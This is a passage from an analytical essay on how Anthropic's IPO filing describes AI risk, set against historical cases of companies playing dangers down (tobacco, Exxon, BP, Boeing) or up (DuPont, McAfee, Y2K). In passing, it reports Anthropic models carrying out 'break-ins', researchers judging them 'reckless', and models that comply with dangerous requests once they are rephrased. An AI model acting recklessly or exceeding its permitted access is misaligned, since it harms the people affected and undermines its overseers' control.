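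Researchers could also test the wording by showing the risk factors to a few hundred investors who know little about Anthropic and asking what odds of extinction they think its chief executive would give. If the typical answer was 1%, the filing understated his view in practice. Mowshowitz's complaint about the grammar would matter much less if the typical answer was 15%.

Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus treats harms such as lost jobs and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. The company even listed its own warnings as a risk, because its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement"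 about the risks to everyone else.

His complaint doesn't apply to the passage on page 186, where Anthropic described harm to society without presenting it as a business problem. Elsewhere the criticism is largely right, but it applies to prospectuses in general, because securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt the investment. A company that describes risks in those terms isn't necessarily hiding anything.

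### How other developers compare

Mills wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in an IPO filing. If so, SpaceX described xAI's risks more mildly when it listed in June, although Elon Musk has compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Both companies had to follow the same American rules on risk factors, so the law alone can't explain Anthropic's sentence. Public warnings by Anthropic's staff were probably part of the reason for it, because leaving out extinction would have looked strange a few weeks after Hubinger's post.

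SpaceX also depends less on AI than Anthropic does. If a disaster made both companies' models worthless, SpaceX would still have its rockets and satellites, while Anthropic would have almost nothing left. SpaceX's lawyers could therefore reasonably give AI less space in its disclosures to investors, even if Musk were more frightened of AI than Amodei is.

The same goes for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which describe their risks to investors in annual reports and earn most of their money from other products. Mills's claim is about companies going public, so it doesn't cover how these three describe catastrophe or loss of control. It is also a journalist's judgement, not a survey of every prospectus, and it doesn't show how the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax described such risks when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

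A company's silence about extinction would mean different things depending on what its leaders believe. Readers would want to know why Musk's company left it out, given his past warnings, but executives who have always thought the fear far-fetched could omit it sincerely. Counting the filings that mention catastrophe would therefore show which companies are unusual, but not which are understating the risk their leaders see.

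### Since Anthropic's listing

Anthropic apparently left the sentence on existential risk unchanged when it amended its filing in November to add a price range. The wording DMNews quoted from the prospectus on November 20 matches what ABC News quoted on October 27.

Criticism of Anthropic has grown. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement about the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hendrycks runs the center, so the newsletter is not a neutral source on the statement's importance. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reported critics' view that the listing would test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. A week later, *Inside Anthropic's culture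 clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it.

On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei proposed AI policies and described Anthropic's internal safety work, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. This suggests that a listing does not immediately silence executives. It is weaker evidence that they will be equally frank about bad news, since describing safety work can reassure investors as well as warn them.

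Anthropic must next review its full list of risks for its 2026 annual report. By then it may have finished assessing the incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, which it promised to do in September. Investors can then check whether the company adds that incident to the four it has already described, and whether it tells them that its own researchers found the models reckless.

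## What happened in industries that played their dangers down?

Anthropic has yet to publish its first annual report, so there is little evidence of how a listed AI developer handles bad news over the years, but older industries have a longer record. Cigarette makers, Exxon, BP, Boeing and Facebook all had public shareholders, and in each case someone later compared what the company said about a danger with what its own staff knew. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, is a useful comparison because it misstated a danger even though it had no share price to protect.

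### Tobacco

In 1953, as the public grew more worried about the health risks of smoking, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response and jointly hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky than others. A safer cigarette might have sold well, but advertising it as safer would have implied that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous.

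The federal appeals ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009) summarizes the evidence of what cigarette companies knew. From the 1950s on, their own research made them increasingly sure that smoking caused disease, and they acknowledged this internally as fact. They also knew that nicotine was addictive and designed their cigarettes to keep people addicted.

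On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. In it, they said that smoking was not a proven cause of lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health and that more research was necessary. The industry kept to this position for more than forty years and paid for some of the research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of their public relations firm, persuaded the companies to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt.

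*The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* reports that cigarette consumption dropped 6% in 1954 and then rose again. We would expect this if the industry's reassurance worked, but many smokers were addicted and might have gone back to cigarettes anyway.

Low-tar cigarettes were a subtler deception. The companies promoted them to worried smokers as a healthier choice, although they knew by the early 1970s that smokers made up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply, smoking more or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. The advertised tar levels were therefore a poor guide to how much tar reached a smoker's lungs.

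The full story came out through lawsuits. The U.S. Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law, and the trial lasted nine months, with almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. But she found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

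An appeals court had already decided that the government could not use the racketeering law to take the companies' past profits, so Kessler ordered them to publish corrections. The companies fought over the details for years. The first corrective advertisements appeared in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. Signs did not go up in nearly 200,000 shops until October 2023, almost seventy years after the Frank Statement, Tobacco Control Laws reports. The companies' earlier settlements with the 50 states cost them far more than the corrections did.

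Unlike the others, Liggett, the smallest defendant, admitted that smoking caused cancer and was addictive, and it helped the authorities with their cases against the other companies. Kessler imposed no orders on it. Liggett sold the same product and faced much the same risk of lawsuits, so the incentive to deny the harm did not determine how every company behaved.

### Exxon

Exxon's scientists warned its executives about global warming from 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003, and compared each with the warming that followed, up to 2019.

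Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the observed trend. The number rose to 12 after the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. On average the projections showed 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The average was 67%, so the typical error was about a third as large as the no-warming forecast's. The projections that the climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

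In public the company stressed what it didn't know. A 1988 internal memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet had "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change" to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because "the models simply are not that good". A 1982 company projection had put the difference at 1.3°C. The company's projections were uncertain by about 21% either way, but that was close to the 16% for academics' projections, and the range never included the possibility of no human-caused warming.

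Exxon gave these accounts to newspaper readers, television viewers and its own shareholders. But it didn't keep the science entirely secret. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers, and specialists could have read the first in 1985. If the argument is right, the company's offence was to tell the public something that its scientists' published work contradicted.

Supran and colleagues describe publicity and lobbying campaigns to delay action on the climate, but Exxon's gain is hard to measure because nobody knows how much earlier strict rules would have arrived without them. In 2015, journalists uncovered internal documents that revealed the gap between what Exxon knew and what it said publicly. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have since sued Exxon and other oil companies.

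Two of the three researchers have given expert input to some of those lawsuits, and a grant note for Supran and colleagues' paper lists the Rockefeller Family Fund, so they are not neutral. But anyone can check their comparison of old projections with thermometer records. They could study only the internal documents that had become public, which is a more serious limit.

### New York's case against Exxon

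The best-known attempt to punish Exxon under securities law failed. New York's attorney general spent three and a half years on investigation and pretrial work, obtained millions of pages of documents and went to trial in October 2019. New York law also made the case easier to prove, because it did not require the state to show that Exxon meant to deceive anyone or that any investor had relied on what it said.

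The case was much narrower than the public argument about climate science. Exxon told investors that its planning included an assumed price for carbon, called a proxy cost, to account for future climate rules. New York alleged that the company used lower costs than it had disclosed when it evaluated particular projects, and so made itself look better prepared than it was.

Justice Barry Ostrager rejected all of this in a decision that Exxon's lawyer, Anderson (2020), later sent to a federal court. He found that Exxon had disclosed both kinds of cost by 2014. The state had promised to call investors who felt misled, but none testified. The two reports at the centre of the case had no effect on the share price when Exxon published them, and almost no analysts' reports mentioned proxy costs. The Los Angeles Times (2019) called the ruling "a striking rejection" of the state's claim. New York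 did not appeal.

To show that the deception had inflated the share price, the state pointed to three later dates on which, it said, the truth came out. Its expert found a statistically significant fall after only one of them, a January 2016 news report that California was investigating Exxon. If the share price fell then because the deception had come to light, shareholders had lost about $460 million. But the report concerned climate science and did not mention the proxy costs at issue. Two months earlier, a similar report about New York's own investigation had produced no significant fall. Ostrager also thought that shares might drop because investors dislike investigations, whether or not the company has done anything wrong.

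A lawsuit over an AI developer's safety report could fail in the same way. If professional investors ignore what a company says about catastrophe, a court may conclude that those statements weren't important to them. The defence could cite the S&P analyst who told Axios that the end of civilization did not usually come up in meetings.

Ostrager wrote in his verdict that he had decided "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and he did not consider whether Exxon had spent decades misleading the public about climate science.

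### BP

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. Nine days later BP told investors that the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels a day. The SEC (2012) alleged that BP already had at least five estimates or sets of data pointing to a much higher flow, one as high as 146,000 barrels a day, and none suggesting that 5,000 was the maximum or the best guess.

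BP repeated the low figure to investors twice more by May 4, the second time by citing a government estimate. Its executives publicly defended the number and dismissed outsiders' higher estimates as scaremongering. In August a group of government and academic experts put the flow at between 52,700 and 62,200 barrels a day, more than ten times BP's figure, but BP never corrected its filings.

BP's highest internal figure was also badly wrong, at more than twice the official estimate, so the company didn't know the right answer in April. But it gave investors a single reassuring number when it could have told them that its estimates varied enormously and that most were far above 5,000.

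The obvious gain for BP from understating the flow of oil was that it appeared to owe less. The SEC argued that the low figures also understated BP's liability for the spill, according to a summary of the complaint in an NYU database. If a company owes $1,000 in fines and damages for every barrel, an extra 50,000 barrels a day adds $50 million a day to what investors expect it to pay.

BP paid $525 million to settle with the SEC over the Gulf oil spill, at the time the third-largest penalty in the agency's history. ThinkAdvisor's *BP to Pay $4.5 Billion in Gulf Spill; SEC Levies Huge Penalty* (2012) reports that the settlement was part of a wider deal in which BP also agreed to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges. Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that "a company can't hide critical information simply because it fears the backlash."

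The penalty for misleading investors was large by the SEC's standards but small compared with the cost of the disaster. BP (2012) announced that the settlement, which included this penalty, would add about $3.85 billion to the $38.1 billion it had already set aside for the accident. The penalty was a little over 1% of the total. An executive who saw those figures beforehand would have put nearly all their effort into preventing a spill and hardly any into describing one accurately.

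### Boeing

Boeing's case is the closest to what might happen at an AI company, because it began with an internal safety review. After a nearly new 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing found in its review that MCAS, flight control software, posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", and started to redesign it.

A month after the crash, Boeing issued a press release that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved. According to the SEC (2022), the company picked out facts from an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. It assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", and left out both the review's conclusion and the redesign.

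Airlines kept flying the plane. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet. About six weeks later Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the plane's certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on this.

Before the second crash, Boeing gained less than four months to keep the plane in service and repair the software without public alarm. Its executives may well have expected to finish in time. If they had finished, few people outside the company might ever have learned how the November press release compared with the safety review.

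Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Muilenburg had already lost his job in December 2019, according to DW's *Boeing to pay $200 million over misleading info on 737 MAX*. The SEC found that they had been negligent, not that they had set out to deceive. In its order, quoted in NYU's database, the SEC faulted Boeing for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in what the company told the public after the accidents. A company can mislead the public this way without planning to, simply because the people who write its reassuring statements do not have to check them against the latest safety findings.

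### Facebook

By December 2015 Facebook knew that a researcher had improperly sold data on tens of millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, according to the complaint as quoted in NYU's database. For more than two years the company kept telling investors that people "may" improperly access or use its data. It also told reporters investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019).

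Facebook avoided a scandal for two years, during which advertisers and users had no particular reason to leave. It disclosed the misuse of user data in March 2018, and its share price fell. The next year it paid the SEC $100 million without admitting or denying the charges.

The SEC also alleged that Facebook had no specific procedure for passing the results of such investigations to the people who prepared its public filings. The lawyers who kept the word "may" in the annual report might not have known that it was out of date. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety researchers and securities lawyers rarely talk. Anthropic, however, told investors that attackers had already got around its safeguards, so that information had evidently reached the people who wrote its disclosures.

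Facebook's privacy regulator penalized it more heavily than the SEC did. Fry (2019), in *Facebook Fined Again*, notes that Facebook had just agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion for allegedly breaching an earlier order on data misuse. That was fifty times what it paid the SEC for misleading its shareholders.

### Purdue, a private company

The stock market does not explain all of this. Purdue Pharma, which three brothers named Sackler bought in 1952, was still privately owned when it began to sell OxyContin in 1996. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* gives a commercial reason for the drug. The patents on Purdue's earlier painkiller were going to expire, and the company needed something to replace the lost sales.

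OxyContin released its dose slowly over 12 hours, and Purdue claimed that this reduced its potential for abuse. But crushing a tablet was already known to extract 68% of the drug at once, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*. The label said that the risk of addiction and misuse was low. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's approval of the label made this claim more credible, although *When Public Health Goes Wrong* finds that no evidence supported it.

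Purdue aimed the message at doctors. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the company expanded its sales force from 318 people to 671 and paid them annual bonuses of up to $240,000, on top of an average salary of $55,000. Those bonuses gave sales representatives a far more direct reason to play down addiction than a few shares would give most employees.

Prescriptions of OxyContin for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002, according to The Conversation. CASW's *What Happened to the Poster Children of OxyContin?* reports that annual sales eventually came close to $3 billion. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* cites research that found the drug's introduction and marketing played a leading part in the growth of overdose deaths.

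Reports of abuse appeared from 2000. By 2003 the federal drug enforcement agency was calling Purdue's marketing "aggressive, excessive and inappropriate", according to *Pills and the damage done*. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue paid about $600 million over misleading claims that the drug was not addictive, and three executives pleaded guilty and paid another $34.5 million. The $600 million was equal to about ten weeks' revenue at the later peak in sales. Facing thousands of further lawsuits, Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

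Even then, the public had not seen most of the evidence. The Justice Department sealed the record of its investigation after the guilty pleas, and it stayed sealed until someone leaked it to the journalist Barry Meier in 2017, according to ProMarket.

Purdue shows that a company doesn't need public shareholders to misstate a danger. Its owners received the profits directly, and limited liability protected them from much of the cost, as it does shareholders of a listed company. But one private company can't show whether listing makes such conduct more or less common. That would require comparing many listed and private companies.

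### How long the gap lasted

The six cases differ most in how soon outsiders found out.

| Company | Main audience for the reassurance | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers | Smokers | More than 40 years | Lawsuits and internal documents |
| Exxon | The general public | Decades | Journalists who found internal documents |
| BP | Investors and the press | About three months | An official measurement |
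| Boeing | Passengers, airlines and investors | Less than four months | A second crash |
| Facebook | Investors and reporters | More than two years | Its own disclosure |
| Purdue | Doctors | About 11 years | A federal investigation |

Companies could keep reassuring people for longer when the harm was slower and harder to trace. Leaking oil and plane crashes are hard to hide, and independent experts can investigate them within months. Cancer takes decades to appear, and nobody can tell from a single patient which cigarette or company was responsible. Warming is also slow, and the weather varies so much from year to year that company scientists in the early 1980s expected a human effect to become detectable only around 2000.

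In most of these cases the company needed to convince its customers more than its investors. Smokers had to keep buying cigarettes, doctors had to keep writing prescriptions and passengers had to keep boarding planes. Shareholders benefited as long as this continued. A rising share price may have rewarded the executives, but they would have had a reason to reassure customers anyway, because the company depended on sales.

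None of the companies needed to invent much to play down the dangers. BP had several estimates and published a low one. Exxon greatly exaggerated the uncertainty its scientists reported. Boeing took true statements from an official report and left out its own findings. Checking whether each sentence in a filing was true would have missed a good part of what went wrong, which matters for judging AI companies.

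### Where AI is different

The cigarette companies agreed never to tell customers that smoking was dangerous, while AI developers have publicly warned of the danger themselves. Anthropic warned investors about existential risk in writing, and its head of alignment science has gone much further in public. No cigarette company published anything comparable about lung cancer in 1954. After such warnings, AI developers would find it hard to deny the danger for forty years, as the cigarette companies did.

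The harm from AI is also mostly in the future. Lung cancer, oil in the sea, crashed planes and stolen data had all happened by the time anyone accused the companies of playing them down, and experts could count or measure them. If an AI catastrophe never happens, that won't prove that a developer exaggerated the risk, because something with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

Exxon is the partial exception, because in 1977 most of the warming lay ahead and the company's scientists were making predictions, much as AI researchers do now. Researchers could grade those predictions in 2023 because temperature rises gradually and they had decades of measurements. Predictions of extinction can't be graded that way, since there would be one result and nobody to record it, but it is possible to check narrower forecasts. If a developer's staff predicted in an internal memo that their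 next model would be able to break into most company networks by a certain month, someone could later compare the memo with events and with what the company was telling investors at the time.

These differences make outright denial of the danger unlikely, but they do less to rule out false reassurance about a particular product. The low-tar cigarette is a better comparison than the Frank Statement. Tobacco companies sold it as the careful choice to people who already believed smoking was dangerous. An AI developer known for safety is also selling a more careful version of something people fear. A company could be entirely frank about the industry's dangers while overstating its own safeguards.

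Low-tar cigarettes had low tar figures, but smokers who wanted more nicotine found ways to get it. The cigarette companies knew this and advertised the figures anyway. Similarly, an AI model may refuse every dangerous request in a company's tests, then comply when determined users rephrase them. There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic has knowingly promoted misleading test results.

AI developers now have real incidents to explain, and Boeing's four months suggest watching how much of each internal review they include in the public account. Anthropic's researchers judged its models' break-ins more harshly than the company did in its prospectus. The gap is much smaller than Boeing's because Anthropic published both accounts.

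### The cases that nobody knows about

All six companies are famous because somebody caught them, or at least took them to court, so they are a poor guide to how often companies hide dangers. Suppose historians know of ten companies that did. The true total would be 20 if half of all such companies are caught and 80 if only an eighth are, and the ten known cases wouldn't show which is right.

The missing cases also make hiding a danger look less profitable than it is. In an earlier example, disclosing a flaw cost a company 3% of its value, and having someone else expose it cost 15%. If only one hidden flaw in ten ever comes out, companies that hide flaws lose 1.5% on average, half of what they would lose by disclosing them. But anyone who studied only the scandals would see the 15% loss and conclude that hiding a flaw costs more than disclosing it.

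Exposure often depended on luck. Cigarette companies destroyed documents, and the government might have had a weaker case if they had destroyed more. The Purdue record became public because of a leak. Boeing might have repaired its software before the second crash. Histories of corporate deception leave out companies that kept their secrets better or whose products happened not to fail again.

These cases also leave out honest companies. A manufacturer that finds a flaw, announces it and fixes it is rarely the subject of a trial or a book. Without such companies for comparison, nobody can tell what set the dishonest ones apart. All five listed companies here were large and had shareholders, but the same was true of many companies that told the truth.

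The choice of cases may also exaggerate the role of the stock market. A listed company has to publish regular filings, which investigators can compare with its internal records, and the SEC can punish it for any mismatch. Private companies publish less, so even if they misstated dangers just as often, the better-documented scandals would tend to involve listed companies.

Hindsight is another source of bias. Some companies have surely dismissed internal warnings that proved mistaken, and those cases are largely forgotten. Exxon's scientists were right, so its public doubts now look damning. If the planet had not warmed, the same statements might look like good judgement, even though they would still have contradicted the company's own scientists.

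Researchers could avoid most of these problems by choosing companies when they first learn of a danger, before anyone knows how it turns out. For AI, part of such a sample may already exist in the summaries that large developers must regularly send California, whether the news is good or bad. If the state eventually let researchers compare those summaries with what the same companies told investors, the sample would include the honest companies too.

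## Who has profited from playing dangers up?

Cigarette makers and Exxon played down the dangers of their products. A company that sells protection from a danger, or a replacement for something dangerous, has an interest in playing the danger up. Fewer companies are famous for doing that, perhaps partly because an exaggerated danger leaves no disaster to investigate.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

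The American economist Bruce Yandle expected businesses to oppose the proposed federal regulations he began reviewing in 1976, but some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

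Yandle argued that this kind of alliance works best when the public is worried about a real problem and the "solution" also moves money to a well-organized group. The bootleggers don't have to say anything about alcohol, true or false. His theory therefore helps explain why a rule wins support, but it doesn't show whether anyone, including an AI company accused of regulatory capture, exaggerated the danger.

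### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but fought restrictions. Its chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits, and in March 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs.

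DuPont said it had followed the science, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives some evidence for that. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. The 1988 announcement came within a week of a report that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere.

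DuPont also had a financial reason to support limits on CFCs. American demand for CFCs in aerosols had collapsed in the 1970s, leaving producers with too much capacity. CFC prices barely rose in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At seven times the price, it could lose 80% of its volume and still take in 40% more revenue, although the substitutes also cost more to make. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. A DuPont manager later said of the industry that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

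Neither low profits nor the scientific evidence fully explains why DuPont changed sides. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, when DuPont helped organize a trade group to resist new limits. DuPont then changed sides about a year before measurements from aircraft strongly linked chlorine to the ozone hole. The science had made regulation likely, and by 1986 DuPont's environmental manager expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. DuPont probably preferred an international agreement for financial reasons, since it would also bind European competitors, which had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after American companies stopped.

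There is no sign that DuPont exaggerated the danger. In 1987 it still said that the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate cut. However, it shifted its emphasis from the uncertainty to the risk of delay once it had committed to substitutes for the CFCs it had depended on. It also argued against tight limits on HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone, though less than CFCs do.

DuPont's plan worked less well than the company had hoped. Congress taxed windfall profits from CFCs and limited HCFCs anyway, and electronics manufacturers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

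### A trillion dollars of cybercrime

In January 2009 McAfee, a listed company that sold antivirus software, announced that data theft and cybercrime had cost companies worldwide more than $1 trillion the year before. President Obama repeated the figure in a speech that May. The director of the National Security Agency used it in 2012 while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law.

Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), reporting for ProPublica, found that McAfee's $1 trillion estimate of losses appeared in its press release but not in the report it was announcing. McAfee had surveyed about 1,000 executives, who estimated their companies' losses at an average of $4.6 million each, or $4.6 billion in total. McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff then multiplied this total by about 217 to cover all similar companies. Eugene Spafford, one of the Purdue University researchers who had analysed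 the survey, said he was "kind of appalled". His colleague had raised concerns before the release. McAfee stood by the estimate and said Purdue never told it the data could not support the number.

Even a careful survey would have struggled to produce an accurate figure. Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why such estimates tend to be too high. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. If 20 respondents each lost $500, the national estimate is $2 billion. If one of them mistakenly reports $50,000, the estimate rises to $11.9 billion, but if that person reports nothing, it falls only to $1.9 billion. The errors don't cancel out because a reported loss can't go below zero but has no upper limit.

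Even if every answer were checked, the estimate could still be far off, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. If cybercrime losses were as concentrated as American wealth, one of those 20 victims would account for about half of the total, and a survey that missed that person would give a far lower figure. Victims may also be more likely than other people to respond. If they are five times as likely, a survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold. And if 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent losses, half of the reported losses could be false.

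McAfee's survey, which Florêncio and Herley did not discuss by name, had a similar weakness because it multiplied unverified estimates from a small group. The true cost could also have been higher in places, because companies often don't know that someone has copied their data, or don't admit it. McAfee's closest competitor, Symantec, later put the annual cost of cybercrime at $110 billion, about a ninth of McAfee's figure, according to Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime*. Both companies sold protection, and there was so little solid data that a vendor could defend almost any number.

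Officials made these figures seem more reliable than they were. Another popular estimate was that American companies lost $250 billion a year to intellectual property theft. The US trade representative's office told ProPublica that this seemed to be an industry figure and pointed to a Chamber of Commerce paper. The paper credited the FBI, but the FBI said it had not developed the number.

### Who counts as ill?

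Moynihan, Heath and Henry (2002), in *Selling sickness*, accused drug companies of "disease mongering", which they defined as "widening the boundaries of treatable illness in order to expand markets". They described alliances of company staff, doctors and patient groups that presented conditions as widespread, serious and treatable. The alliances tended to ignore or play down the possibility that a condition was mild or would pass without treatment.

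A wider definition of a disease brings in patients who have less to gain from treatment. If a drug prevents a quarter of strokes, doctors must treat 40 people with a 10% risk of a stroke to prevent one. If a new definition adds people with a 1% risk, doctors must treat 400 of those people to prevent one stroke, and all 400 face the side effects. The company earns as much from each new patient as from each existing one. It doesn't have to say anything false about the drug, because where illness begins is partly a matter of judgement.

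Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, later studied expert panels that set the definitions of common conditions. Where panels published disclosures, about 75% of members had multiple financial ties to companies active in the field, according to *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*. Few panels reported on the possible harms of widening a definition. The companies would profit if more people were diagnosed, but this doesn't prove that money changed the definitions. Companies seek out leading experts, and early treatment of conditions such as high blood pressure can help patients.

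### The year 2000

Early programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion worldwide on the problem, and very little went wrong when the date arrived. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had predicted there would be little disruption, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. Martyn Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, argued in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the threat was real and that repairs had made the consequences much milder.

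Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Year 2000 body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country tried to repair only critical systems. A British task force warned travellers to avoid Italy around the new year, but nothing serious happened there. Small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared also had few problems. Consultants at Gartner had expected 35% of failures during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000 as in 1999. Since Quiggin knew of no critical failures in 1999, he saw no reason to expect any in 2000.

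Thomas's best evidence comes from tests. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to December 31, 1999, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in only about three, but it would have had to stop any production line whose controller failed, because it could not sell food that might be undercooked.

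The two men disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin favoured vigorously repairing critical systems and fixing the rest when they failed. Italy is good evidence for that policy, but poor evidence that critical systems needed no work, since Italy repaired some of them. It may also have benefited from software that American suppliers had already corrected. Fixing systems when they fail requires someone to notice the failure. Gulf Times describes a medical system that began to miscalculate in January 2000, so that high-risk women were wrongly told they needed no further tests.

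Some sellers exploited the fear. Thomas says suppliers forced customers into unnecessary upgrades, sometimes by refusing to certify equipment they knew contained no clock. But Quiggin, though sceptical, thinks the sellers "merely amplified and took advantage of a concern that was already well-developed". He mainly blames lopsided incentives inside organizations. A manager who spent too much could credit the spending for the lack of trouble, while one who spent nothing could face a lawsuit if a computer failed. Lawyers have a similar reason to add warnings to a prospectus.

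### Do AI developers sell the remedy?

In these cases, the companies that gained from alarm all sold a remedy for the danger or a substitute for its source. DuPont is the most useful comparison for AI because it also made the hazard. It resisted the alarm while it had no profitable substitute and supported limits once it expected to have one.

AI developers create the hazard and can also sell a defence against some of the dangers. The table lists only what a developer could sell in response to each fear. It leaves out any benefit a developer might hope to get from a frightening model sounding powerful.

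| Danger | What a developer could sell | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | AI that finds and fixes security flaws | Overstate, unless customers blame its own models |
| Misuse of open models | Closed models | Overstate, if it sells only closed models |
| Biological weapons | Little, since other companies make vaccines | Understate |
| Losing control of AI | A more careful version of the same technology | Overstate the danger from rivals and understate its own |

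Anthropic was in a position similar to McAfee's when it warned about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and gave selected organizations access to it. But McAfee's business was protection, while Anthropic sells AI for every kind of work. If a developer earned 5% of its revenue from security products, and a scare raised those sales by half but cut its other sales by 3%, its total revenue would fall by about 0.4%. The same scare would raise the revenue of a company that sold only security products by 50%.

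The risk of extinction fits this pattern worst. DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it had substitutes to sell to the same customers. A ban on training more powerful models would leave Anthropic with the models it already had, because it has no safer technology that the ban would exempt. A rule against open models is closer to the CFC case, since some users of open models would have to switch to closed ones.

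### Why exaggeration is hard to prove

A warning that prevents a disaster can look like a false alarm. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real and that, if it is, the chance of a disaster is 80% without precautions and 4% with them. If nobody takes precautions and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real drops to about 17%. If everyone takes precautions and nothing happens, it drops only to about 49%, so the experts have learned almost nothing. Twenty-five years after the Year 2000 repairs, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

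Researchers can get around this by finding someone who ignored the warning, as Quiggin did with Italy. If a developer restricts a model because it could break into most banks, researchers could wait until equally capable models are widely available, then check what happened to banks that still hadn't prepared. No such comparison is possible for extinction, because everyone would share the same outcome.

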